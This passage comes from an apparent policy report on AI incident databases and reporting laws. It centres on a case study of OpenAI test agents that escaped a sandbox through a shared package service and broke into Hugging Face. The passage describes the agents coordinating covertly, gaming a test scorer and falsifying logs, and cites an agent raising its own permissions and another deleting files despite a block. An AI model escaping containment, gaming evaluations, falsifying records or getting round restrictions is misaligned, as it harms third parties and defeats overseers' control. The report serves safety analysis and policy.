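A broad statement is also enough for a match. If the shop were a listed company, a sentence in its annual report saying that its AI "may disclose personal information" would count as covering the leak. Almost half of the valid matches the researchers checked were based on a sentence about a company's AI as a whole. Such statements would not help anyone find out which safeguards failed.

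Filings are an even worse substitute for reports from inside laboratories. The study excludes private companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, although its records link OpenAI to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet, Google's parent. It also starts from events that were already public. Its incidents run to 6 September 2026, so it omits the Gemini breaches in May, which became public 12 days after that date.

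### Should reporting start with security or with harm?

McGregor advises governments to collect reports of AI *security* incidents first and broaden the scope later. Governments have coordinated information about software vulnerabilities for decades, and most people accept that sharing it serves both companies and the public. Collecting evidence of harm is politically harder, because it could increase the liabilities of powerful companies. McGregor also wants governments to label the data as covering only security incidents, so that nobody mistakes it for a record of everything that goes wrong.

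The opposing view is that such a register would leave out many of the people AI hurts. For example, the Arkansas algorithm cut disabled people's care without any attack. Allmendinger and colleagues cite changes to Google's search algorithms that reduced traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%. Alphabet's filings did not mention that type of risk before or after the changes. Across all companies, the filings left out 98% of what the study calls social system harms, which include disinformation and the concentration of power.

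Allmendinger and colleagues argue that companies should publicly disclose the risks their AI poses to people, even when those risks cost investors nothing. Injuries in US mines, for example, fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. Where companies have no financial reason to mention a harm, the researchers suggest that authorities could use fines to create such a reason.

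McGregor expects liability to make companies keep quiet, while Allmendinger and colleagues expect financial consequences to bring harms into the open. Both may be right, but about different kinds of documents. A general warning to investors can protect a company in court, so more legal risk should produce more warnings. A detailed account of how three safeguards failed could help the other side, and the study found that companies hardly ever publish anything so specific.

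Security incidents seem the better place to start for detecting joint failures. Security researchers routinely report weaknesses before anybody exploits them, so a register that followed this practice could accept reports of partial failures. A register that starts with harm would tend to omit the same events as the AIID. However, a security register would reveal little about safeguards against biased decisions or bad medical advice, so a government that took McGregor's advice would need to follow through on broadening the scope later.

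### Searching public posts

Users of AI systems often post about odd behaviour long before a journalist hears of it, if one ever does. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched such posts for scheming, which they define as an AI system's covert pursuit of goals that its developer or user did not intend. They also included related behaviour, such as openly ignoring an instruction.

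Researchers searched X, formerly Twitter, for posts that mentioned AI and some sign of trouble and that contained an image or a link to a chat. They found about 3.4 million posts from five months. One language model filtered out most of the irrelevant posts, and another scored the remaining 183,420 from 0 to 9 for the strength of their evidence. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 698 incidents that scored at least 5. The AI Incident Database (AIID) had captured only a small fraction of them.

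Some of these posts identify a safeguard more clearly than a typical news story does. In one, an agent blocked from deleting files found another way to delete them. In another, OpenAI's coding agent Codex noted that it was in read-only mode, then raised its own permissions and wrote a file. Researchers could use such cases to learn how agents get around particular restrictions.

Incidents collected from users' posts would be a poor basis for measuring dependence between safeguards, because people have little reason to post a screenshot of a block that worked and a user sees only some of the safeguards around a model. The number of incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, but the researchers cannot tell how much of this came from worse behaviour by agents, wider use of them or more interest in posting about them. They also have no count of interactions without an incident.

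The method also misses events inside laboratories because the researchers wanted evidence from ordinary use and told their scoring model to identify experiments and tests so that they could exclude them. Anthropic's six runs would not have qualified even if an employee had posted the transcripts, which confidentiality rules make unlikely. Shaffer Shane and colleagues think the true rate of such behaviour is almost certainly higher than their data suggest, but that measuring the difference would require developers' internal monitoring data.

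## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion as the databases recorded it

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The AIID and the AIM both recorded the event. OpenAI, Hugging Face and a team of outside researchers also published detailed accounts, so readers can check the database entries against far more evidence than is available for most AI incidents.

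OpenAI was running AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. The agents worked in a sandbox with no direct internet access. From 8 July some of them reached the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they attacked Hugging Face. They ran commands on 41 of its production servers, took credentials and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion three days later, without knowing whose agents they were. The public still did not know when Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) appeared on 20 July. OpenAI announced the next day that the agents were its own.

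The agents were trying to cheat on the test, according to the Hugging Face timeline quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they report that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack, mostly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

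### Incident 1604

According to the two-sentence description in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* (2026), OpenAI's models got past the sandbox's network boundary after finding a weakness in a "package-registry proxy". They then allegedly reached Hugging Face's production systems and some test solutions before Hugging Face detected and contained them. The description therefore covers two safeguards: the network boundary, which failed, and Hugging Face's detection and containment, which eventually worked.

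Six dated editor's notes cover the period from early July to 25 September. According to the first, the agents "coordinated through infrastructure they had created". They created a message board, but they built it on the same internal package service that gave them a way onto the internet. Two safeguards therefore depended on one component, but the note implies that the agents supplied the infrastructure themselves. The notes don't mention any event before July or any alert at OpenAI.

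The entry lists eight implicated systems. One of them, "OpenAI research testing infrastructure", presumably covers the sandbox, the network controls and the monitoring.

On 24 November 2026 the entry had 12 reports. Three were official responses, one from Hugging Face and two from OpenAI, which is unusually good for the AIID. But the entry lacked OpenAI's technical report and the METR and Redwood investigation, both published 90 days earlier, on 26 August. The AIID's rules favour documents of this kind, so most likely nobody had submitted these two or an overworked editor had not reached them. The entry included only the introduction of a September technical reconstruction of the attack.

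The attached news stories include some of what the description leaves out. *The Washington Post* reported that OpenAI's staff took weeks to notice a "chilling leap" by its systems in the spring. *The New York Times* reported that two employees had warned executives about security months before the attack and were ignored. Neither story affects the entry's searchable fields.

### Five entries in the OECD's monitor

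The AIM spread the event over at least five entries:

- OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* gives no date for the attack. Its summary describes an attempt to cheat on a test and adds that nobody's customer data was stolen.
- OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* dates the attack 11 to 13 July, as OpenAI does, and adds that OpenAI failed to notice it for days.
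- OECD's *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026) dates it 22 July, nine days after it ended and a day after OpenAI's announcement.
- OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Autonomously Coordinate and Execute Cyberattacks on Hugging Face* describes months of secret coordination and attacks on both OpenAI and Hugging Face.
- OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* combines the attack with a different event, in which thousands of OpenAI agents took over a German programming site and posted more than 18,000 messages.

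All five entries have the same two harm labels, "Economic/Property" and "Reputational". The automatic explanation in the first entry, however, bases the classification on the disruption of critical infrastructure, which is not one of the entry's labels. The labels are reasonable, but they would fit almost any break-in at a company.

The monitor's four-day limit on adding articles to an event explains some of the split. The story came out in stages: Hugging Face's disclosure on 16 July, OpenAI's on 21 July, a talk by OpenAI staff at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August, and the reports of 26 August. The fourth entry evidently draws on coverage of the talk. The limit explains the first and third entries less well, since both seem to come from articles published within a day or two of OpenAI's announcement. The monitor's news supplier had probably grouped those articles separately,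 and the final duplicate check then failed to join them. The fifth entry instead treats two events as one.

Counting entries would give five escapes, although there was only one. The common cause would also be hard to find, although the databases contain parts of it. The automatic explanation of the OECD's fourth entry describes the agents communicating through "a shared package repository", and the AIID's description connects a package-registry proxy with the agents' internet access. A reader who compared the two records and guessed that they referred to the same software could work out that two safeguards had depended on it.

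### Which safeguards failed

The fullest company account is the *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which OpenAI published on 26 August. It explains that the agents needed to install software while they worked. OpenAI gave them access to an internal package service, a copy of a product called Artifactory, so they would not have to contact public sites.

The table below gives the state of each safeguard during the intrusion. OpenAI's report has no such table, and some of the classifications are debatable.

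| Safeguard | State | What it shared with other safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Production classifiers, standing instructions and automatic review of actions | Switched off by choice | One decision to test the models without them |
| The models' own training | Failed in about 700 agents | The main model had trained while earlier gaps in the package service were open |
| Container isolation | Failed on 9 July | Unknown |
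| Outbound network controls | Held for a time, then failed | The package service |
| Separation between runs | Failed | The package service |
| Internal alerts | Failed until 19 July | Unknown |
| Human response | Unknown, because no alert reached the responders | Depended on the internal alerts |
| Hugging Face's own detection | Failed for more than two days, then held | Nothing known in common with OpenAI's safeguards |

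The production safeguards were off, so they did not fail. OpenAI leaves them off in these tests, as Anthropic did, to measure what a model can do without them. Their absence made everything else in the table more important.

Container isolation failed, but this may not have mattered much for the escape, because some agents had already reached the internet on 8 July, the day before others broke out of their containers. The outbound network controls had some success. Three attempts to reach outside addresses failed on 6 July, and the controls stopped another on 9 July before the same agent found a way round them.

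It is harder to tell whether separation between runs was a failed safeguard or a missing one. OpenAI gave each run its own container, but Wijk and colleagues understand that the package service was not designed to keep its users apart. If so, OpenAI relied on a separation that its shared software never provided.

OpenAI's monitoring did not alert the human responders to the attack between 11 and 13 July, so they had no chance to respond and should not count as a further failed layer. On 19 July, staff did receive an alert about agents attacking OpenAI's own systems, and they began to stop the tests five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert.

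Hugging Face's detection is the only safeguard in the table that ended the attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a system in which language models sort through security signals and connect related ones. Detection was slow, however. According to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary by the Italian technology company noze, several of Hugging Face's detection layers produced signals during the attack, but nothing combined them or raised their priority in time. The first known leak from a production server came early on Saturday 11 July, and the agents' last action was nearly 58 hours later. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes "any day of the week", which suggests that the weekend contributed to the delay.

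(One set of safeguards also got in the way of another. When Hugging Face asked commercial AI models to analyse the attack, their guardrails refused, because the requests contained real attack commands. It had to use an open-weight model on its own servers.)

### What the failed safeguards had in common

The package service is the clearest common cause of failure, because OpenAI's outbound controls and its separation between runs both depended on it. Agents that misused it could reach the internet and tell one another how to do so. An auditor who reviewed the two safeguards separately on paper might have mistaken them for two independent layers.

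An unrepaired hole in the sandbox may also have weakened a second safeguard during training, the model's own tendency to stay within its task. According to OpenAI, the internal research model behind most of the attack had trained while agents were already using the service to exchange messages and reach the internet. Training sometimes rewarded agents for using tools in unintended ways, and OpenAI found that such behaviour became more common during one of the runs that produced the model. A record that lists only the state of each safeguard on the day of an incident would not show this possible link.

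The difficulty of the tasks may have contributed to the joint failure. No model has solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks (22%), and some of these are probably impossible. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. As Eckhardt and Lee's theory predicts for hard inputs, safeguards that looked reliable on ordinary tasks could all have been more likely to fail on the same hard ones. Comparing the 198 tasks with the other 700 would help to show how much of the joint failure came from difficulty and how much from the shared service. OpenAI has the data for this comparison but has not published it.

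OpenAI concluded that controls for preventing, detecting and limiting an attack must be independent of one another. It plans two layers of network isolation, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding infrastructure. This is a sensible response to the problem with the package service, but OpenAI gives no measurements of how independent the new layers are.

The failures at Hugging Face also had a common cause. According to noze, a single stolen credential gave the agents administrator access to several internal clusters because the account had been set up incorrectly. However, OpenAI reports that Hugging Face's systems refused one agent's attempts to read more of a cluster than its stolen credentials allowed. Neither database has a place to record such a small partial failure within a much larger event.

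### The warnings from May to July

The agents had misused the package service for months before the attack. OpenAI dates their first unexpected file there to 20 April. The table lists the main precursors, the response to each, and how the databases might have treated each one if OpenAI had published it at the time and the press had covered it.

| Date | What happened | Response at the time | AIID, if public | AIM, if in the news |
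|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent tried to reach the internet through the package service and failed | None reported | No, because a built-in control worked, but possibly an issue | Hazard |
| 12–13 May | Agents began to leave one another messages on the service | None reported | Probably an issue | Possibly a hazard |
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet, and some used exposed credentials of Hugging Face users to create pages there | An internal team saw some of the messages and internet access; OpenAI reports no further step | Possibly an incident | Incident or hazard |
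| 26 June – 4 July | Agents took administrator control of the service, which crashed on 4 July | Staff let the test continue after an alert on 27 June, then rebuilt the service after the crash | Probably an incident | Incident or hazard |

None of them was public at the time, so neither database could have included them. OpenAI first described the message board on 5 August, 12 weeks after it began.

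With publicity, the AIID's near-harm rule would still have excluded the attempt of 8 May, because one of OpenAI's own safeguards stopped it. The later events have a better claim. On 26 May agents used accounts that belonged to people outside OpenAI, so the exclusion for failures that stay inside testing would not clearly apply. The June compromise resembles incident 1803, in which an OpenAI agent reportedly broke into one of the company's own servers. (OpenAI has no evidence that the events of 26 May on Hugging Face's site contributed to the July attack, but they showed the same weakness.)

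The alert of 27 June is the most informative of these warnings. OpenAI's monitoring tool detected suspicious activity in the research network, and responders correctly traced it to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using the package service as a message board and a way to move through the network. The on-call staff then advised that the test did not need to stop. A record with a single field for "monitoring" would not show that the alert and the investigation worked but the decision failed.

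The response to the crash was much stronger. Within two days OpenAI took the compromised service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, stopped giving new runs a shared credential, blocked the weaknesses it knew about and reported one to the software's developer. Tests resumed on 7 July. Early on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online, agents used a separate weakness to get back on the internet. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not appreciate the message board, although one team had seen it in May and responders had written it up in June.

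Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI says that, with the benefit of hindsight, "some early signals" could have led to an earlier response. That explanation seems fair for the first weeks of May, since a stray file on a package server is easy to overlook. It is less convincing for 27 June, when OpenAI's staff had the main facts.

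### Would the production safeguards have worked?

OpenAI claims that the safeguards it had switched off, or had not yet applied to research, would have caught the attack. It offers four pieces of evidence:

- Its classifiers would have flagged the agents' risky ExploitGym answers as unsafe.
- In preliminary experiments, the software and standing instructions around its coding agent Codex could cut the models' tendency to attack systems outside their task to less than 1% of its previous level.
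- An automatic reviewer, a second model that checks risky actions before an agent carries them out, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI tested.
- Its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

These are the company's own findings, and no outside group has tested them. Wijk and colleagues think the classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but the scope they had agreed with OpenAI did not include testing this. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims.

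The classifier result is also weaker than it sounds, because ExploitGym asks models to write working attacks, and a filter against dangerous cyber work should flag even an honest answer. OpenAI could not have run the test with that filter blocking answers, and the result does not show that the filter could distinguish an assigned attack from an unauthorised one. The automatic reviewer's result is more useful because it concerns particular actions. But OpenAI reports each safeguard separately, so "most" does not show whether the other safeguards would have caught the rest.

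Monitoring depends on accurate records, and the agents worked on ways to falsify theirs. Wijk and colleagues found successful small-scale falsification in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors see. Both statements may be true if they refer to different logs, but outsiders cannot check whether they do.

OpenAI limited the outside investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the warnings in May and the alert of 19 July. It could also remove non-public information from the investigators' text, though they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. The three investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They say they cannot rule out that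 it misled them. Someone designing independent safeguards would not normally have a model investigate an attack it took part in, but using Sol let the investigators cover about 1,300 very long transcripts in the time they had.

Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not publish the prompt it gave the agents in the test. Wijk and colleagues report that the instructions clearly restricted agents to one intended weakness in each target program. This makes a misleading prompt, which may have contributed to Anthropic's breaches, a less likely cause here, but the full wording would be better evidence.

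### One joint failure and no rate

The safeguard table shows that OpenAI's outbound controls and its separation between runs failed during the same attack because both depended on the package service. The internal alerts also failed, but OpenAI has not explained whether they had anything in common with the other two. The failure was complete for the first theft of data from Hugging Face, which no safeguard at either company prevented. Hugging Face's detection did prevent whatever the agents would have done after 13 July.

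Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and that about 700 joined the attack. That share, perhaps a few per cent, is not a rate of joint failure, because the 700 agents were not separate tests of the safeguards. They shared credentials and methods, and once a few had found a way out, the rest could use it. The event counts once in the AIID, five times in the AIM and about 700 times in a tally of agents, and none of these figures is a count of demands on the safeguards.

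The reports also do not show how often the safeguards worked. OpenAI mentions a few blocked attempts in its account of the attack, but these are not a complete count.

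## What AI incident-reporting laws ask for

Laws can make companies report failures that no journalist would hear about. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require AI developers to report certain incidents, and a bill in the US Congress would create a voluntary federal scheme.

Two hypothetical events help compare these laws. In the first, an AI agent working on its developer's own servers writes a command that would copy the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to a server outside the company.

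- *Partial failure:* A filter on the agent's commands lets this one through. A monitor notices the transfer starting and stops it.
- *Joint failure:* The filter and the monitor both miss the command. A firewall refuses the connection.

Neither event hurts anyone, and no data leaves the company.

### Who has to report, and from when

| Law or bill | Status | Who reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
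| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Rules for high-risk systems start in December 2027 and August 2028 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 2 to 15 days |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Applies since August 2025 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" |
| California, SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Frontier developers | 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Frontier developers | 72 hours |
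| Illinois, SB 315 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Frontier developers | 72 hours |
| US Congress, H.R. 9333 | Bill introduced on 18 June 2026 | Anyone who volunteers | None |

The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems in July 2026. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) had given August 2026 as the start of the reporting duty for these systems. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*The National Law Review*, 2026), an amending law moved the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that the EU already regulates, such as medical devices. Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so it should have little practical effect before December 2027.

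The three state laws apply to developers of frontier models, which they define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Neither the furniture shop nor a small company that sold it the filter would have to report under any of them.

### California's four kinds of incident

SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of a collection of AI laws, there are four kinds:

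- Somebody gains access to a model's weights without permission, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and does harm. The law reserves the term for risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
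- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

Only the last of these can cover an event without harm, so the duty to report either invented event depends on whether the agent deceived anyone. The developer might have to report either event if the agent disguised the command as a routine backup and the deception also pointed to a greater risk of catastrophe, but not if the agent misunderstood its task and wrote the command openly.

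The number of failed safeguards does not affect whether a developer must report an incident. If an expired certificate silently disabled both the developer's filter and its monitor, the two failures would clearly share a cause, but the developer would not have to report them as long as its firewall held.

The cases from 2026 are hard to fit into these categories. The breaches during Anthropic's tests probably fall outside them, because nobody was injured, the known damage was far below $1 billion, and nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the models were trying to deceive the company. The Hugging Face intrusion comes closer, because some of OpenAI's agents falsified their records while taking a test designed to measure hacking skill, not deception. But lawyers could argue about whether the falsification showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.

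### The trigger that New York gave up

The version of New York's law that the legislature passed in June 2025 was broader than the current one. It also covered a critical failure of a developer's technical or administrative controls that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if no harm followed. The joint failure of the filter and the monitor might well have qualified, and perhaps the filter's failure alone.

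This part was dropped in negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), she reportedly threatened to veto the bill unless California's law replaced its entire text. The bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, negotiated a compromise that kept some of New York's provisions but took much of its wording from California. Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the compromise would replace it, and she signed the replacement text on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026).

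New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now lists the same four kinds of critical safety incident as California's law, in almost the same words. So does Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed in July 2026. Each invented event would therefore have the same outcome in all three states.

### Serious incidents in the EU

The EU sets a much lower bar for harm. Under the AI Act, a serious incident is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

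- a death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

One serious injury is enough. An algorithm that wrongly cut disabled people's care, like the one in Arkansas, would probably qualify too. But the harm must have happened, so a provider of a high-risk system would not have to report a transfer that a monitor or firewall had stopped. (The shop's assistant would be outside Article 73 even after the threat to its customer, because answering customers' email is not one of the Act's high-risk uses.)

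Article 55 covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable models on the market. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes the duty to "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents and possible corrective measures. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives the details. It is a voluntary document that companies can sign and follow to show they comply with the Act.

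The Code also sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches that involve a model, including cyberattacks and a model copying its own weights to an outside system. If the firewall had also failed and the weights had been copied out, a signatory would probably have had to report it to the EU's AI Office. In California, the same incident would be reportable only if the model had used deception or the incident had caused physical or catastrophic harm.

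Near misses can also reach the AI Office through reports of serious incidents. Under the Code, these reports should include any related patterns from the signatory's monitoring of the released model, such as data on near misses. A company whose model weights leaked in June might therefore have to disclose that a firewall had stopped a similar attempt in May. This would be good evidence of a precursor, but the company would only have to disclose it if a serious incident followed. A company could also argue that an event in its own laboratory is not part of monitoring a released model.

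### A bill about flaws

H.R. 9333 focuses on reporting weaknesses rather than harm. Representatives Deborah Ross, Jeff Hurd and Don Beyer introduced the bill, and U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026) records its referral to the House science committee. Ross then proposed replacing the full text with U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026).

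The replacement would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, run a voluntary reporting programme and set up or adapt a national database. The replacement defines a flaw as conditions or behaviours that allow an AI system to violate a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. The definition does not depend on "the presence of malicious intent or related harm".

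Both invented events would reveal flaws that the developer could report. The developer could also report the expired certificate, even if it had not yet let any commands through. This kind of database could be a good place to collect common causes, because a credential or service that several safeguards rely on can itself be a flaw.

The bill's database would be less useful for measuring how often safeguards fail together, because a single flaw can affect many demands (occasions when a safeguard has to act). If one weakness in a filter let through 900 commands and the monitor caught 800 of them, the database might hold one entry for the filter and neither count. The bill has no fixed list of questions for people filing reports, so NIST and the groups it consults would have to decide whether to ask for these counts.

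Incidents get more cautious treatment than flaws. NIST would convene interested groups to "consider the development of a process" for tracking incidents, and to assess whether voluntary tracking would be useful and worth the cost. It would have three years to report to Congress.

A second bill would go further by making developers report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Secretary of Commerce (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*). The bill, H.R. 9477, was introduced on 25 June 2026 (U.S. House of Representatives, *AI Incident Reporting Act*, 2026).

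### What a report has to contain

The official form in each of the three states has to include four items:

1. the date of the incident
2. the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
3. "a short and plain statement" describing it
4. whether it was associated with internal use of a model

Illinois requires developers to supply only the first three, although its form must have room for all four. No state requires a list of the safeguards in place or an account of which failed and which worked.

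A developer's explanation of why an incident qualifies for reporting could still reveal a failed safeguard. To report an incident of deception, the developer has to explain how the model managed to "subvert the controls or monitoring", which would be hard to do without naming at least one control. But the developer would not need to mention a safeguard that failed for some other reason. If the model tricked a filter while an expired certificate kept a monitor switched off, a report about the filter alone could satisfy the law.

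The short deadlines make a full explanation even less likely. A developer in New York or Illinois must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred. OpenAI published its technical report on the Hugging Face intrusion about five weeks after announcing that the agents were its own. All three states let developers amend a report when they learn more, but none requires it, so the state might never learn of a shared cause that engineers find in the fifth week.

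The New York office that administers the RAISE Act may consider additional reporting requirements, including for "post-critical safety incident information". It could use this power to require a follow-up report on each safeguard. The wording is broad enough that the office might also try to collect information about failures that caused no harm, though a developer could object that this would restore what the legislature had removed.

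### How far a root-cause analysis would go

The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to having companies report which safeguards failed. Ezell and colleagues found that its third draft called for the "chain of events" behind an incident and a "root cause analysis", and criticised the EU for not explaining how to carry out the analysis or what information to use. The final Code keeps both and adds that the analysis should cover the factors behind the model's harmful output, including any failure or circumvention of the company's measures against systemic risk.

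The Commission published a form for these requirements on 4 November 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* (2025), the form's fields follow the information listed in the Code.

If a company filled in this form honestly after an escape in which the filter, the monitor and the firewall had all failed, the AI Office should learn of all three failures. If one expired certificate had caused them all, a competent root-cause analysis should find it. The Code gives companies up to 60 days after resolving an incident to file a final report, which is enough time for a proper investigation.

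That is an advance on the state laws, but reports under the Code need not cover safeguards that worked or those that the failing command never reached. Without this information, the AI Office could not tell whether the company had three safeguards or ten. The Code also has no explicit requirement to report whether the failures were connected. A company could describe three separate faults, as the fishbone diagrams in the MIT tracker might, and still provide everything the Code requires.

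If the furniture shop had built its own filter, the model's developer might have no record of what the filter did. Under the Code, the developer is only expected to provide information to the best of its knowledge.

The rules for high-risk systems are less specific about what an initial report must contain. Article 73 requires the provider to investigate after reporting, assess the risk and take corrective action. It also requires the provider to tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This would help preserve evidence about which safeguards failed, which engineers can easily erase when they repair a system in a hurry.

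The Commission published draft guidance and a separate template for these reports in September 2025. The draft clarifies what counts as a serious incident and who must do what, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* (2025). According to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*, the EU also wants its monitoring to align with the AIM and the OECD's common reporting framework. This would make reports easier to compare across countries but would not add information about safeguards.

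The table lists what triggers each report, what it contains and who reads it. Its second column covers both invented events because no law or bill treats the joint failure differently from the partial one.

| Law or bill | Would it collect the two invented events? | Closest it comes to asking which safeguards failed | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 73 | No | A duty to investigate, and to preserve evidence of causes | National authorities |
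| EU, Article 55 and Code | Not by themselves, but possibly as near-miss data after a serious incident | "Root cause analysis", including failed measures against systemic risk | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| California, SB 53 | Only if the model used deception and showed a greater catastrophic risk | "Subvert the controls or monitoring" | The Office of Emergency Services |
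| New York, RAISE Act | As in California | The same words, and a power to seek "post-critical safety incident information" | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois, SB 315 | As in California | "Subvert the controls or monitoring" | The state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
| H.R. 9333 | Yes, as flaws, if the developer volunteers them | "Failure modes", one of the terms that NIST would help to define | A national database, with rules on public disclosure still to be worked out |

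### Who can read the reports

California has had a working incident-reporting system since SB 53 took effect. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal where developers and members of the public can file confidential reports. The page gives no count of reports received, so outsiders cannot tell whether the state has received any.

Researchers cannot request the reports either, because all three states exempt them from their public-records laws. Officials may share the reports with other parts of government. Each state must publish an annual summary with "anonymized and aggregated information". California's first is due from January 2027, New York's from January 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029. The summaries must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

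Aggregation could remove the information needed to study dependence between safeguard failures. Suppose that filters failed in 12 of the 20 incidents covered by a summary, and monitors failed in 9. Both could have failed together in as few as 1 incident or as many as 9. To be useful, the summary would have to count each combination of failures. But because there are only a few frontier developers, officials might worry that a detailed combination would reveal which company it came from.

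The EU's reports go to regulators, and the AI Act does not generally require their publication. According to act legal, the Commission has made clear that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. This answers part of McGregor's concern about liability, but a court could still order a company to hand over its documents. The state laws' exemptions likewise cover public-records requests, not lawsuits.

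According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026), Illinois will require large developers to pay for an annual independent audit from 2028, which neither California nor New York requires. Auditors will have access to the materials they reasonably need, and developers must publish a redacted copy of the auditors' report. The auditors will check whether a company has complied with its safety obligations, including the plan it must publish for managing catastrophic risk. They might come across logs of joint failures but are not required to count such failures.

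### Why the laws stop at serious harm

California's legislature wrote in the law that it wanted to alert the public and policymakers to serious risks from the most advanced systems while "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It also wanted the authorities to hear of emerging dangers in time to respond. Illinois lawmakers gave similar reasons. In the Daily Herald's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, the House sponsor, Daniel Didech, presents the law as protection against "the most catastrophic risks".

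A high reporting threshold makes sense for an emergency service, because an office that received a report of every blocked command could easily overlook the one that required evacuating a building. Fast reporting is also a burden for companies. Fisher Phillips' *New York governor signs sweeping AI safety law* describes the 72-hour deadline as one of the most contentious points in the New York negotiations. A developer that had to explain every partial failure within three days would have good grounds for complaint.

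These arguments are weaker against slower, routine reporting. The need to protect small companies doesn't justify exempting large ones, since all three laws already separate out developers with annual revenue above $500 million. In California, these large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. The published safety plans behind those assessments must address the risk of a model getting around oversight. California therefore already has a regular, confidential channel for information about laboratory safeguards. A developer could use it to report how often its filter and monitor had failed together, but the law does not require those counts.

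## How nuclear power, aviation and chemical plants record failed safeguards

The operator of an American nuclear power plant must report a single fault that disables several safeguards, even if nobody needed the equipment while it was out of order. California would not require an AI developer to report an equivalent fault, such as an expired certificate that silently disabled a filter and a monitor, as long as the firewall held. European aviation authorities score the barriers that remained between an event and an accident, and chemical companies count how often their plants call on safety systems.

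### One cause, two trains

Reactors have more than one copy of most safety equipment. A *train* is a set of pumps, valves and other equipment that can perform a safety function by itself. A *channel* is a set of instruments that can detect a problem and send a signal by itself.

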